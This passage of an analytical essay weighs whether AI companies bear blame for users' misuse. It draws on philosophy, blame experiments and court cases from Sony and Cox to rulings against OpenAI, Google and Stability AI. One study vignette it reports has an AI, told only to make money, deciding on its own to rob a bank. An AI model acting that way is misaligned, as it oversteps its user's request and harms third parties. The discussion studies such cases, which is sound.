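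These verdicts depended on what the supplier could tell about the particular customer, how bad the harm would be and how burdensome it would be to refuse or to check, not on whether the wrongdoer was free. A defender of premise (3) could reply that, because the wrongdoer acts freely, suppliers are innocent by default until one of these facts counts against them. That seems right, and it is enough to protect the locksmith, but not a company that has such facts available to it.

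### Users who cannot choose well

Premise (3) is weakest when the user is a child or a person in crisis. Williams's own conditions for an intervening act exclude many such users, because the later person replaces the earlier one only if he is old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing, and not under pressure that the earlier person created. A twelve-year-old who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be too young to meet these conditions, and perhaps does not fully know what he is doing. He has still done something wrong, and his parents and school should deal with it. But even under the strictest version of the rule, the company could not rely on his choice.

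When people in crisis use a chatbot, the user and the victim are often the same person. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into discussing methods of suicide may well be breaking its usage policy, but it would be grotesque to excuse the company on that ground. The lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI after their teenage son's death concerns such a user.

Courts have not been consistent about impaired choice. In *Kennedy* the House of Lords treated a drug addict as a free and informed adult. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this strange, because philosophers use the addict reaching for his drug as a standard example of someone who isn't free. In *Field*, by contrast, the Court of Appeal held that the victim's decision was not informed. Field pretended to love his victim, secretly drugged him for months to make him think he was losing his mind, and one evening encouraged him to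 drink large amounts of whisky, hoping that it would kill him. The victim knew that it was whisky and agreed to drink it, but the court upheld the conviction because he didn't know that Field wanted him dead.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers Feinberg's explanation of *Field*, that the drinking was partly Field's doing because he had spent months giving his victim reasons to drink. The comparison is limited, since AI companies don't want their users dead. But the explanation does apply when a lonely person has talked to a chatbot every day for months. If those conversations deepened his despair, the company can't treat the choice he made in that state as entirely his own.

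The company might answer that he was already vulnerable and needed only the slightest push. On Feinberg's account, that would normally count in its favour, because the user's own troubles would mostly explain what he did, unless the company had knowingly exploited his weakness. Most companies fall between innocent bystanders and exploiters, since they know that some of their users are children or in despair but usually don't know which ones. They are in the same position as the chemical supplier, except that their customers are less able to look after themselves.

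### "Someone else would have supplied it"

A company can also point out that if it had turned the user away, he would have gone to a rival. Kiener's point about unused backups implies that the rival isn't responsible, but it doesn't show why the company that supplied the user is. Gardner gives a fuller reply, using the example of an arms dealer.

Gardner grants that if the dealer retired, a competitor might deliver the same weapons on the same day at the same price. But each dealer must justify his own sales. A dealer can use the competitors' sales he displaced as a justification only if he dealt in arms in order to displace them, which hardly any arms dealer does. Gardner says the same of someone who lends a burglar tools that the burglar didn't strictly need. The tools helped, so the lender must justify lending them, even if the break-in would have happened anyway.

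A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may find this unsatisfying, because the dealer's motive makes no difference to the people his weapons kill. But the defence also has trouble on consequentialist grounds, because replacements are rarely exact. The rival service may cost more, clone voices less well or ask for proof of consent, and some would-be fraudsters give up when the easy option is closed. And if every seller may excuse itself because others would sell anyway, all of them are excused for a trade they could have stopped together.

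The defence can work in one kind of case, where a company enters the market because the existing services are careless, and then draws customers away from them. To meet Gardner's condition, it would have to show that this was among its reasons. To be convincing, it would also need evidence that fraud fell as a result. A company that is no more careful than its rivals cannot make this argument.

In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf describe how software developers use the defence in practice. They draw on a 2022 study in which David Widder and colleagues interviewed people working on an open-source deepfake tool, which puts one person's face on another's body in a video. Some saw their own work as insignificant because equivalent tools were on the way. Others said that the software was only a tool, or that the open-source licence prevented them from controlling its uses,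 although they had chosen the licence themselves. Still others felt responsible and were trying to make harmful uses harder.

### What AI makers can foresee

Grodzinsky and colleagues judge whether a developer shares responsibility for what others do with its software by asking how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, whether its purpose is general or special, and how much the developer controls or knows about its future users. The developer of software that matches DNA samples has much more responsibility for its use than the developer of a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, has for the programs people write with it. For AI these features conflict, because it is risky and hard to control but also general in purpose. A voice-cloning service does one thing and uses recordings of identifiable people, so its developer's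 responsibility is closer to that of the DNA software's developer.

Their conclusion about control is the best support in this literature for a usage policy. They think it can be argued that developers are less responsible when they limit who can use their software, for example through a high price or enforceable contract terms. On this view, open-source developers are more responsible because they have less control, even if they have done nothing wrong. This makes sense if the blame is for releasing something that nobody can control afterwards, although people are usually less responsible for what they can't control. But on this argument a policy reduces responsibility only as far as it controls users, so a rule that the company makes no attempt to enforce reduces it very little.

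Some researchers argue that makers of civilian systems are responsible for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, whatever they intended, and that the use of civilian AI in armed conflict is reasonably foreseeable, in supporting roles and in clashes that fall short of war. They suggest that developers could reduce their responsibility by testing for military capabilities from several perspectives, watermarking a model's parameters so that others can trace it, and monitoring and reporting its use in conflicts. Each of these measures requires a developer to do more than prohibit military use in a usage policy.

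Foreseeability can't be the whole test, however. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that it matters because a result that someone could not have been expected to foresee gave them no reason to act differently, so it would be unfair to blame them for it. But a foreseeable result gives them only one reason among others. The developer of a general-purpose model can foresee almost every crime that involves writing, and also a great deal of good. It is to blame when the danger gave it a strong enough reason to act differently.

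### Whom people blame

In two recent experiments, members of the public allocated blame for harm that AI helped to cause. Their answers don't establish who deserves blame, but they are relevant to premise (3), because much of the authority of Hart and Honoré's rule comes from its fit with common sense.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants. In one, 159 people read about a bank hack. About half read that a malicious user had told an AI system to break into accounts at a particular bank. They also read that the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but had released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Each participant rated the user, the developer and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100.

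Participants gave the user 87.5 for blame, the developer 77.8 and the AI 49.2. They also thought the developer could foresee the harm better than the user, by 80.8 to 71.3. In an earlier study with the same hack but no developer in the story, the user's blame was about 87. Adding a guilty developer therefore left the user's blame about the same, as we would expect if blame adds up instead of shifting. The comparison is between separate groups, however. This developer was also plainly reckless, so the result doesn't show how people would judge a careful company.

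Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented lawsuits. Participants had to divide 100% of the fault among the parties, so more for one always meant less for another. In one lawsuit, a man cloned an influencer's voice for his own amusement, using one AI tool and several older programs, and shared the recordings on a fan forum whose rules forbade fakes of real people. A stranger used one recording to convince the influencer's husband that she had been kidnapped, and he paid $100,000.

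Nguyen and colleagues wrote a story in which a recording fools a husband and nobody can tell whether an AI company's tool made it. Of the 52 verdicts they tabulated on this story, 44 gave the company no fault. The participants seem to have wanted evidence that the company's product played a part before blaming the company, as most theories of complicity would.

Blame that people put on the AI itself is more worrying. Over a third of the participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one lawsuit. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the user or the victim received at least part of its share. Much of this was rescaling, with everybody's percentage rising in proportion, but in 26 verdicts the user, the victim or both gained more than that. So a company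 may escape some blame because people first blame the AI and then shift that blame to the user or the victim. All the participants had university degrees, unlike most real juries, and neither experiment varied whether the company had a usage policy.

The other half of Carro and Lagnado's participants did read something close to a usage policy. In their version, the user asked the AI only to make money quickly and then went grocery shopping, and the AI decided on its own to rob the bank. The developer had skipped proper security tests but said it expected users to supervise the system continuously. Participants rated the user's blame at 36.4 and the developer's at 82.2. The skipped tests may account for most of that gap, since the study had no version in which the developer had tested properly and still expected users to supervise the system.

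## Knowledge and intent: from Sony to Cox

For more than a century, American judges have decided cases about businesses that sell useful products which some customers use to do wrong. Many of the leading cases are about copyright. Film studios and record companies can't sue everyone who copies their work at home, so they sue whoever supplied the means of copying. The two sides have mostly fought over whether a supplier is liable if it knew what its customers were doing, or only if it wanted them to do it.

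The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes two doctrines that judges developed because the Copyright Act doesn't settle when one person is liable for another's infringement. Vicarious liability applies to someone who profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, such as the owner of a venue where a band plays songs without permission. Contributory liability applies to someone who helps or encourages the infringement, and it matters more to a company whose customers misuse its product.

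Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) begins its history of contributory liability with a 1911 case about a film of the novel *Ben Hur*. The Kalem Company made the film without the publisher's permission and sold it to dealers. Kalem argued that it had only sold film and that other people had put on the infringing shows. The Supreme Court held Kalem liable because it had advertised the film for that use. Justice Holmes contrasted Kalem with a liquor seller who merely knows or suspects that a buyer plans something illegal, which courts had not considered enough for liability.

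### The video recorder

In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984, Universal and Disney sued Sony, the maker of an early home video recorder called the Betamax, because viewers were using it to tape their films off the television. They wanted damages and an order that would either stop the sales or make the machine unable to record copyrighted programmes. They sought nothing from the viewers, and the only one they named as a defendant was a client of their own law firm who kept some of his tapes only because their lawyers asked him to.

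Both sides surveyed several hundred Betamax owners and found that most used the machine mainly to record a programme, watch it once later, and then erase it. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not object to this. So did Fred Rogers, who presented a children's programme, and Ochoa suspects that his testimony decided the case.

The Betamax came with something like a usage policy. Its instruction booklet warned that programmes might be copyrighted and that recording them without permission might be against the law. The trial judge noted the warning when he ruled for Sony, but he relied more on a comparison with typewriters, cameras and photocopiers. People also use those to infringe copyright, and he thought commerce would suffer if manufacturers were liable whenever they could guess that some buyers would infringe. The appeals court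 disagreed, because people bought the Betamax mainly to copy television and virtually all television was copyrighted.

The Supreme Court restored Sony's victory by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller a contributory infringer if the equipment is merely capable of substantial non-infringing (lawful) uses. Taping a programme to watch later was such a use, partly because many copyright owners didn't object and partly because the Court considered it fair use, which needs no permission. The justices borrowed the rule from patent law, which protects sellers of ordinary goods that infringers can also use.

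Sony was not liable merely because it could be expected to know that some buyers would infringe. Its only contact with buyers was at the moment of sale, whereas the suppliers held liable in earlier cases could control the use and had authorised it. An open-weight model resembles the Betamax because its developer usually cannot see how it is used once someone has downloaded it. A chatbot that runs on the company's own computers is much less like the Betamax, because the company's contact with users continues.

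### File-sharing software

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Because nothing passed through a central server, neither company could see who was copying what. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. The lower courts still ruled for the companies, reasoning that the programs had lawful uses and that the companies did not know of specific infringements at a time when they could have stopped them.

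In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside (the opinion is on FindLaw). It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe is liable for the resulting infringements, even if the product also has lawful uses. Lawyers call this inducement. The justices explained that *Sony* bars judges from inferring a bad purpose merely from the sale of a product with substantial lawful uses, but does not require them to ignore other evidence of purpose.

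There was plenty of evidence of intent. Grokster and StreamCast had both tried to attract the users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that the record industry was suing. StreamCast drafted an advertisement asking where users went when the lights went off at Napster, and its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was to get sued, for the publicity. Both companies helped people who e-mailed about playing copyrighted films they had downloaded. Both earned their money from advertising, so they gained from every extra download, and most downloads were illegal.

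The Court also noted that neither company had tried to develop a filter, but a footnote limits the point. Without other evidence of intent, a company isn't liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement if its product has substantial lawful uses, because holding it liable "would tread too close to the *Sony* safe harbor". Sony's recorder had nothing in it to block copyrighted programmes, so if that omission alone had been enough, Sony would have lost, and every maker of a general-purpose tool would have had a duty to design it against copying. A company may also have innocent reasons for not building a filter, such as cost or technical difficulty, but these are much less believable when it has already courted pirates.

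Grokster even seems to have e-mailed its users warnings about infringing files after copyright owners threatened it, but it never blocked anyone. StreamCast blocked only people it suspected of monitoring its network for infringement. The warnings did not help Grokster. This suggests that if an image generator's terms prohibited fake nudes while its advertisements promised to undress anyone, judges would treat the advertisements as better evidence of the company's purpose than the prohibition.

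The justices disagreed about how much lawful use is "substantial". Justice Ginsburg, joined by two others, thought Grokster had offered little more than anecdotes of lawful use. Justice Breyer, also joined by two others, thought the evidence was enough and that a product's lawful uses could grow with time. The majority left the question open.

### The Cox verdict

Meanwhile, the appeals courts were using a broader test. In a 1971 case about concert promotion, one of them had held that anyone who knows of infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is liable. Under this test, a supplier could be liable for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing, even if it wanted them to stop. According to Ochoa, the lower courts relied on the test for more than fifty years.

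The U.S. Supreme Court used that test to decide *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers, and its contract forbids them to use the connection to copy or share anything that infringes copyright. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony Music and other record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used for illegal file-sharing.

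After the second of these notices about an account, Cox sent the subscriber a warning. After more notices, it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and heard the warning directly. After thirteen, Cox could close the account. It closed 32 accounts for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. The record companies also quoted Cox employees who were unwilling to act on the notices because they wanted to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

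The jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed the verdict, rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online, so Cox earned nothing extra from infringement. It cancelled the award so that a jury could recalculate it. But it upheld contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is exactly the kind of conduct the doctrine is meant to cover.

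On 25 March 2026 all nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Internet access has many substantial lawful uses, and Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe. Knowing about infringement and responding weakly to it is not enough to make a provider liable.

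Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out other kinds of fault-based liability that, in her view, *Grokster* had expressly left open. She imagined a customer who tells a provider that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider can sell him one without risking liability.

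She also thought the ruling had left the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, with little effect. The Act protects internet providers from liability if they adopt and reasonably implement a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Providers have little need for this protection if they face no liability for serving known infringers. Justice Thomas replied that the Act only creates a defence and does not make anyone liable.

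### What the warnings were worth

Cox's warnings and suspensions served as evidence for both sides. The Fourth Circuit counted Cox's handling of the notices against the company, because it showed that Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular accounts and then chosen to keep those customers. The ban in the contract did not change this, because a supplier can forbid something and still know that it is happening, especially if it keeps a record of breaches.

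The U.S. Supreme Court was looking for intent, so the same records helped Cox. Justice Thomas wrote that the company had "repeatedly discouraged" infringement by sending warnings, suspending service and closing accounts. He mentioned the contractual ban only when he set out the facts, but he cited the steps Cox took to enforce it in his reasons. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) lists the policies alongside the enforcement as evidence in Cox's favour. This reading is reasonable because a company that forbids something is a little less likely to be promoting it.

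Still, Cox probably didn't need the evidence. Record companies have to prove inducement, so a provider that hasn't encouraged infringement doesn't need a ban to defend itself. Cox's lawyer agreed at the hearing that knowledge alone would create no risk of liability, and Justice Sotomayor concluded that the company was now free to drop its warnings. *Knew It But Didn't Stop It*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, concludes that liability no longer depends on whether a provider's compliance programme is adequate. A usage policy would therefore matter most in a doubtful case, such as when a company's advertising hinted at illegal uses without recommending them.

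The 1998 Act set a third standard, which Cox had already failed in an earlier lawsuit. The Fourth Circuit ruled then that Cox could not claim the Act's protection because it had not reasonably implemented its policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. With much the same policy, Cox therefore failed a test of implementation, lost under a test of knowledge and won under a test of intent. Only the implementation test made judges examine how well the policy worked.

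Unlike the intent test, the knowledge test gives companies a reason not to look for misuse, because finding it could make them liable. Patent law deals with this problem through the idea of wilful blindness. In a 2011 case that Ochoa describes, the Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed that the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An AI company that suspected fraud on its service and switched off its monitoring to avoid finding it might fit that description. A company that had merely neglected to set up monitoring probably would not, because the Court required more than recklessness.

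Baker Botts, another law firm, still advises internet providers to keep their policies on repeat infringers, because abandoning them could support other legal theories and might provoke Congress to act. One of those theories is vicarious liability, which the Court left unchanged.

### Terrorists' posts and smuggled guns

The grandmother lost her money to fraud, so copyright doctrine doesn't cover her case. The common-law doctrine of aiding and abetting fits more closely. It makes a person liable for a wrong they deliberately help someone else commit. The Supreme Court had applied it in two recent cases, which Justice Sotomayor's concurrence in *Cox* summarises.

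In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs alleged that social media platforms had aided an Islamic State terrorist attack by hosting the group's propaganda and recruitment posts, promoting some of them through algorithms, and not doing enough to find and remove them. The Court ruled for the platforms. To be liable for aiding and abetting, a defendant must take part in the wrong consciously and culpably, so as to help it succeed. The platforms had given the group's posts no special treatment, and the connection between their services and the attack was remote.

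In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun manufacturers of aiding the illegal sales that armed its drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico hadn't identified any particular illegal sale that the manufacturers had helped with. They sold to distributors they did not control, who then sold to dealers. Mexico also hadn't plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. Such a general accusation needed evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", which Mexico did not have.

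Both rulings require intent, but they leave more room for liability than the majority did in *Cox*, because judges can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Justice Sotomayor cites an older edition of the American Law Institute's Restatement, which treats a person as intending a result if they act knowing it is substantially certain. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the other person will shoot somebody with it. On this reasoning, the gun dealer who heard his customer's threat could be liable if it left him in no real doubt that the customer would carry it out, but the pistol's manufacturer would not be.

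Cox escaped liability because the notices identified a connection, not a person. The infringer might have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour who had the Wi-Fi password. Some connections belonged to hospitals, universities and smaller internet providers with thousands of users. Justice Sotomayor therefore concluded that the record companies had at most proved indifference.

An AI company often knows more than Cox did. Many accounts have one user, so if an employee of the voice-cloning service read the fraudster's script and left the account open, the company would have very little of the uncertainty that protected Cox from liability. Until an employee reads the script, the company is more like the gun manufacturers, who knew that some of their customers were crooked but not which ones.

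A usage policy makes little difference in either situation, though it might matter if the company applied it unevenly. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* lost partly because the platforms had treated the Islamic State like everyone else. If an AI company quietly stopped enforcing its rules against a profitable customer, it would be giving that customer the kind of special treatment that was missing in *Taamneh*.

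### AI companies after Cox

The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to sue AI companies for what their users do. The first big effect came in the litigation over ChatGPT. The New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers had claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to infringement by the chatbot's users, but they dropped the claim after *Cox*. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright cases, reproduces the resulting orders.

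Judge Stein dismissed the two newspapers' claims "with prejudice", so the newspapers can't bring them again, and refused to let them add new theories of contributory liability against Microsoft. The Center for Investigative Reporting and the publisher Ziff Davis dropped their claims, although Ziff Davis kept the right to revive the part about OpenAI's newer models. The publishers gave up these claims because the Supreme Court had changed the test, and whether OpenAI's terms forbade infringement played no part. The orders don't decide whether OpenAI itself infringes when it copies articles to train its models. Contributory liability also matters less to the film studios suing the image generator Midjourney, because they allege that the company does the copying itself.

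A claim that authors brought against the chipmaker NVIDIA in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* has survived so far, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). It concerns a software toolkit that companies use to build language models. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit, like Cox's internet service, was a general-purpose product with many lawful uses. But the claim focused on scripts, or short programs, allegedly included in the toolkit, whose only job was to download and prepare a dataset called The Pile. The authors said this dataset contained pirated copies of their books.

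On 5 May 2026 the court refused to dismiss the claim, because scripts like that could plausibly have no lawful use. At this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the authors still have to prove what the scripts were for and whether their books were in the dataset. The ruling matters to AI companies because it lets plaintiffs ask a court to examine one part of a product on its own. A general image generator has many lawful uses, but if its developer added a button that only removed people's clothes, a court following *Nazemian* could consider the button separately.

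In a second case that Frankfurt Kurnit discusses, a photographer said he had sent Twitter more than a hundred notices about copies of his pictures and that it had done nothing. Six days after *Cox*, the court let his claims go ahead. It explained in a footnote that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works.

This distinction is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion, since doing nothing after a notice is still only knowledge plus a failure to act. Ochoa predicted that copyright owners would argue that specific knowledge implies intent, and he considers such grounds for avoiding *Cox* tenuous. If other judges adopt the distinction anyway, enforcement will matter again. A company that acts on some complaints will be in a better position than one that acts on none, although nobody yet knows how much a company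 would have to do.

### Is intent a good test of blame?

An AI company might cite *Cox* as a moral argument as well as a legal defence. If the Supreme Court holds that a supplier isn't liable for misuse it neither encouraged nor designed for, perhaps the supplier isn't morally responsible either. Whether this argument works depends on why the justices chose that test, and several of their reasons have little to do with blame.

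In his *Grokster* opinion, also on FindLaw, Justice Breyer argues that inventors need to know before they launch a product whether it could ruin them. Copyright damages are unusually dangerous because a court can award a fixed sum for each work, normally up to $30,000 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If liability had depended on whether Cox did enough about infringement, the company would have had to guess whether it was liable, with a billion dollars at stake. This is a good reason to have a clear rule, but such a rule will let off some people who behaved badly, just as a speed limit is useful even though people can drive dangerously below it.

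Breyer also worried that fear of lawsuits would discourage useful inventions. He credited the rule in *Sony* with protecting photocopiers, search engines and digital video recorders. He doubted that judges could assess technical alternatives, since the studios had insisted that filtering out infringing files was easy while several apparently disinterested computer scientists disagreed. Judges may do well to stay out of such arguments, but a company's own engineers often know whether a safeguard would work. If they know it would be cheap and effective, the judge's uncertainty doesn't excuse the company for leaving it out.

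The justices also deferred to Congress. In *Sony* they pointed out that Congress had rewritten copyright law when earlier inventions such as player pianos and cable television disrupted it, and in *Cox* they declined to extend liability that the statute doesn't mention. Their deference reflects a view about who should make the rules. If Congress took up one of the Congressional Research Service's suggestions and defined what counts as materially contributing to infringement, a provider that behaved exactly as Cox did might be liable, but it would be no more to blame than Cox was.

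The intent test has a moral defence, though. In *Sony*, the U.S. Supreme Court described the underlying problem as deciding when it is "just to hold one individual accountable for the actions of another", and *Grokster* quotes a standard textbook on the law's tendency to put greater responsibility on people who mean to do harm. Someone who intends another person's wrong adopts the wrongdoer's plan and has a stake in its success. StreamCast needed piracy, because its income grew with the number of downloads. Cox would have collected the same monthly fees if every subscriber had stopped infringing. That is a real difference, and most people would think worse of StreamCast.

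But the defence shows only that intending harm makes a supplier more blameworthy. A supplier who doesn't intend harm can still be to blame. The woman who lent her car to a drunk friend and the chemical company that skipped the obvious check were both to blame, though neither wanted anyone hurt. Justice Sotomayor's customer in the shop is a milder example. The Supreme Court's trademark law doesn't require intent to harm either. In 1982 the Court held that a manufacturer shares responsibility for trademark infringement if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa notes that, apart from the words "reason to know", this is almost exactly the standard the Court rejected in *Cox*.

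A better moral argument for Cox is that it had a good reason not to close more accounts. Cutting off a household for one person's downloads punishes everyone who lives there, and Ochoa considers the loss of internet access a disproportionate penalty for alleged copyright infringement. This reason would justify Cox whatever its intentions, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI. A fraudster who loses his voice-cloning account still has internet access, and his family loses nothing. The harm from AI misuse is also often worse. The record companies lost some revenue, while the grandmother lost $9,000 and a classmate in a fake nude may suffer for years.

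It seems best to read *Cox* as answering the narrower question of when a supplier becomes a party to its customer's wrong. Intent is a plausible test for that, and close to the philosopher Christopher Kutz's view that people are accountable for the wrongs they join in. A supplier can still be at fault for its own carelessness, which is why plaintiffs can sue for negligence or a defective product without proving intent. PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels* quotes Cox's statement that internet providers "are not copyright police" and the record industry's complaint that Cox "knowingly facilitated theft". Both could be true. The justices decided only that the industry's complaint, if true, did not make Cox liable for contributory infringement.

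The legal test differs most from ordinary moral judgment in how it treats the severity of the harm. People expect more care from someone who sells explosives than from someone who sells blank tapes. Yet the Court required intent in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, where people had died, just as it did in a dispute about songs. In Justice Sotomayor's account, mere indifference was not enough for aiding and abetting in any of these cases. But people are often blamed for indifference to a fraud or a killing they could easily have helped to prevent, and a company's written prohibition does not show that it cared.

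## Whether the output is the user's act or the developer's

Judges treated Sony and Cox as suppliers because their customers did the copying themselves. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a phishing email may type one sentence and get back five paragraphs that he couldn't have written. If the company running the chatbot has in effect written those paragraphs, the rules for suppliers may not protect it. Premise (2) of the argument for shifting responsibility, that the harm is the user's act, would then be at most partly true.

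### Instrument or maker

In 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an image generator, over pictures of their characters. In its answer to the suit, Midjourney (2025) called its platform "an instrument for user expression" that creates images only at its users' direction, often after a lot of experimenting.

The view that the output is the user's act looks most convincing when two people use the same model and one gets a birthday poem while the other gets a forged hospital letter, because only their requests differ. The user also decides what to do with the result. In Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the lawyer Randall McCarthy says that people often alter a generated image before using it, and that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting".

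The opposite view looks most convincing when the request stays the same and the model changes. Suppose somebody asks two chatbots about a local councillor. One describes her career, while the other adds a bribery conviction that never happened. The requests were identical, so the false claim can't have come from the user. The developer chose the training data, trained the model and usually runs it on its own computers. Robert Rosenberg, another lawyer in the same article, contrasted Midjourney with a site that stores other people's videos: "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work."

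Both comparisons are fair, because an output depends on both the request and the model. A general answer therefore seems unlikely, and the rulings so far have depended on exactly what the injured party complained about.

### Lyrics and libels in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics of nine well-known German songwriters in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns instead of storing texts. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI also argued that users were responsible because ChatGPT could not have produced the lyrics without their input.

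On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled mostly for GEMA. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the judges' explanation in English: "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this." OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them, and designed and operated the models. Users had entered simple prompts, and the models had generated the specific content.

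These users presumably wanted the lyrics, so in one sense they chose the copying. But a person who asks for a song's lyrics supplies only its title, and the model supplies the protected words. The reasoning would be much weaker if a user had pasted in a whole song and asked the model to correct the spelling. OpenAI's responsibility for an output also didn't make it liable for every complaint about that output. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the judges dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI said it would appeal.

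Another case in the same court concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that an overview had wrongly accused a publishing house of running subscription scams and operating under changing names. On 28 May 2026 the court held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, the software had confused the publisher with disreputable companies, and none of the pages it linked to made the accusation.

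Google replied that users know AI answers can be wrong and should check them. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* reports that the judges rejected this, partly because only Google could correct the system. One overview began "Yes", which suggests that somebody had asked about the company's honesty without making an accusation. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's statement that it designs the overviews to "reflect" information already on the web. That defence is weaker here because the accusation was not on the web.

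### Watermarks in London

Getty Images licenses photographs and prints a watermark across each one until a customer pays for it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the British company Stability AI, sometimes put versions of this watermark on new pictures. Getty sued Stability but dropped two copyright claims. It dropped the claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and the claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts at issue. It kept a trade mark claim about the watermarks, which required it to show that Stability itself had used Getty's marks.

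In trade mark law, a company uses a mark only if it actively does something and has direct or indirect control over the act. Google doesn't use the brand names that advertisers choose as search keywords, and Amazon doesn't use the name on a perfume merely by storing the bottles for another seller. Stability said it was in the same position. Its barrister argued that the user was completely in control of the model, but accepted under questioning that this was an overstatement.

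In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, the judge, Smith (2025), relied on evidence from Professor Farid, an expert witness. Farid agreed that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control, but contrasted Stable Diffusion with the editing program Photoshop, where the artist places every pixel. With Stable Diffusion, he said, "at some point I push a button and I lose control". Stability's expert supposed that watermarks appeared because Stability had failed to remove watermarked pictures from its training data. Since nobody wants a watermark across a picture, Smith found it hard to see how users could have any control over when one appeared.

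Stability also pointed to terms that made users wholly responsible for their images. Smith doubted that ordinary users would read and remember the terms, but held that even if they did, it wouldn't follow that Stability had no control over the images. This is as direct an answer as any court has given to the defence that terms of use make an output the user's act. A company and its customers can agree on who will pay, but their agreement doesn't change what the company did.

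The ruling is less helpful to victims of deliberate misuse. Getty's lawyers had earlier accepted that when someone uses the model to make child abuse images, the user commits the offence. Smith agreed, but said watermarks were different because they could appear when nobody had asked for them. She thought consumers' views about who is responsible for an image might depend on whether they had tried to produce it. The distinction is sensible, though she was deciding how consumers would understand a trade mark, not offering a theory of blame.

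### The film studios and Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios accused the company of copying their films both to train its models and in its outputs. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, gives an example from the complaint. The prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" produced an image much like Disney's character. The main claim is direct infringement, meaning that Midjourney itself did the copying. The studios also claim that Midjourney is liable for its subscribers' infringement, in case it succeeds in blaming them.

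Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a filing in which each side set out its position, shows that legal responsibility can depend on who makes the image. The studios asked whether Midjourney "can shift responsibility for direct infringement to its subscribers". Midjourney asked whether the studios could prove "volitional conduct" by the company. American courts often require such conduct for direct infringement, meaning roughly that the defendant did the copying itself and didn't just provide a machine that somebody else operated.

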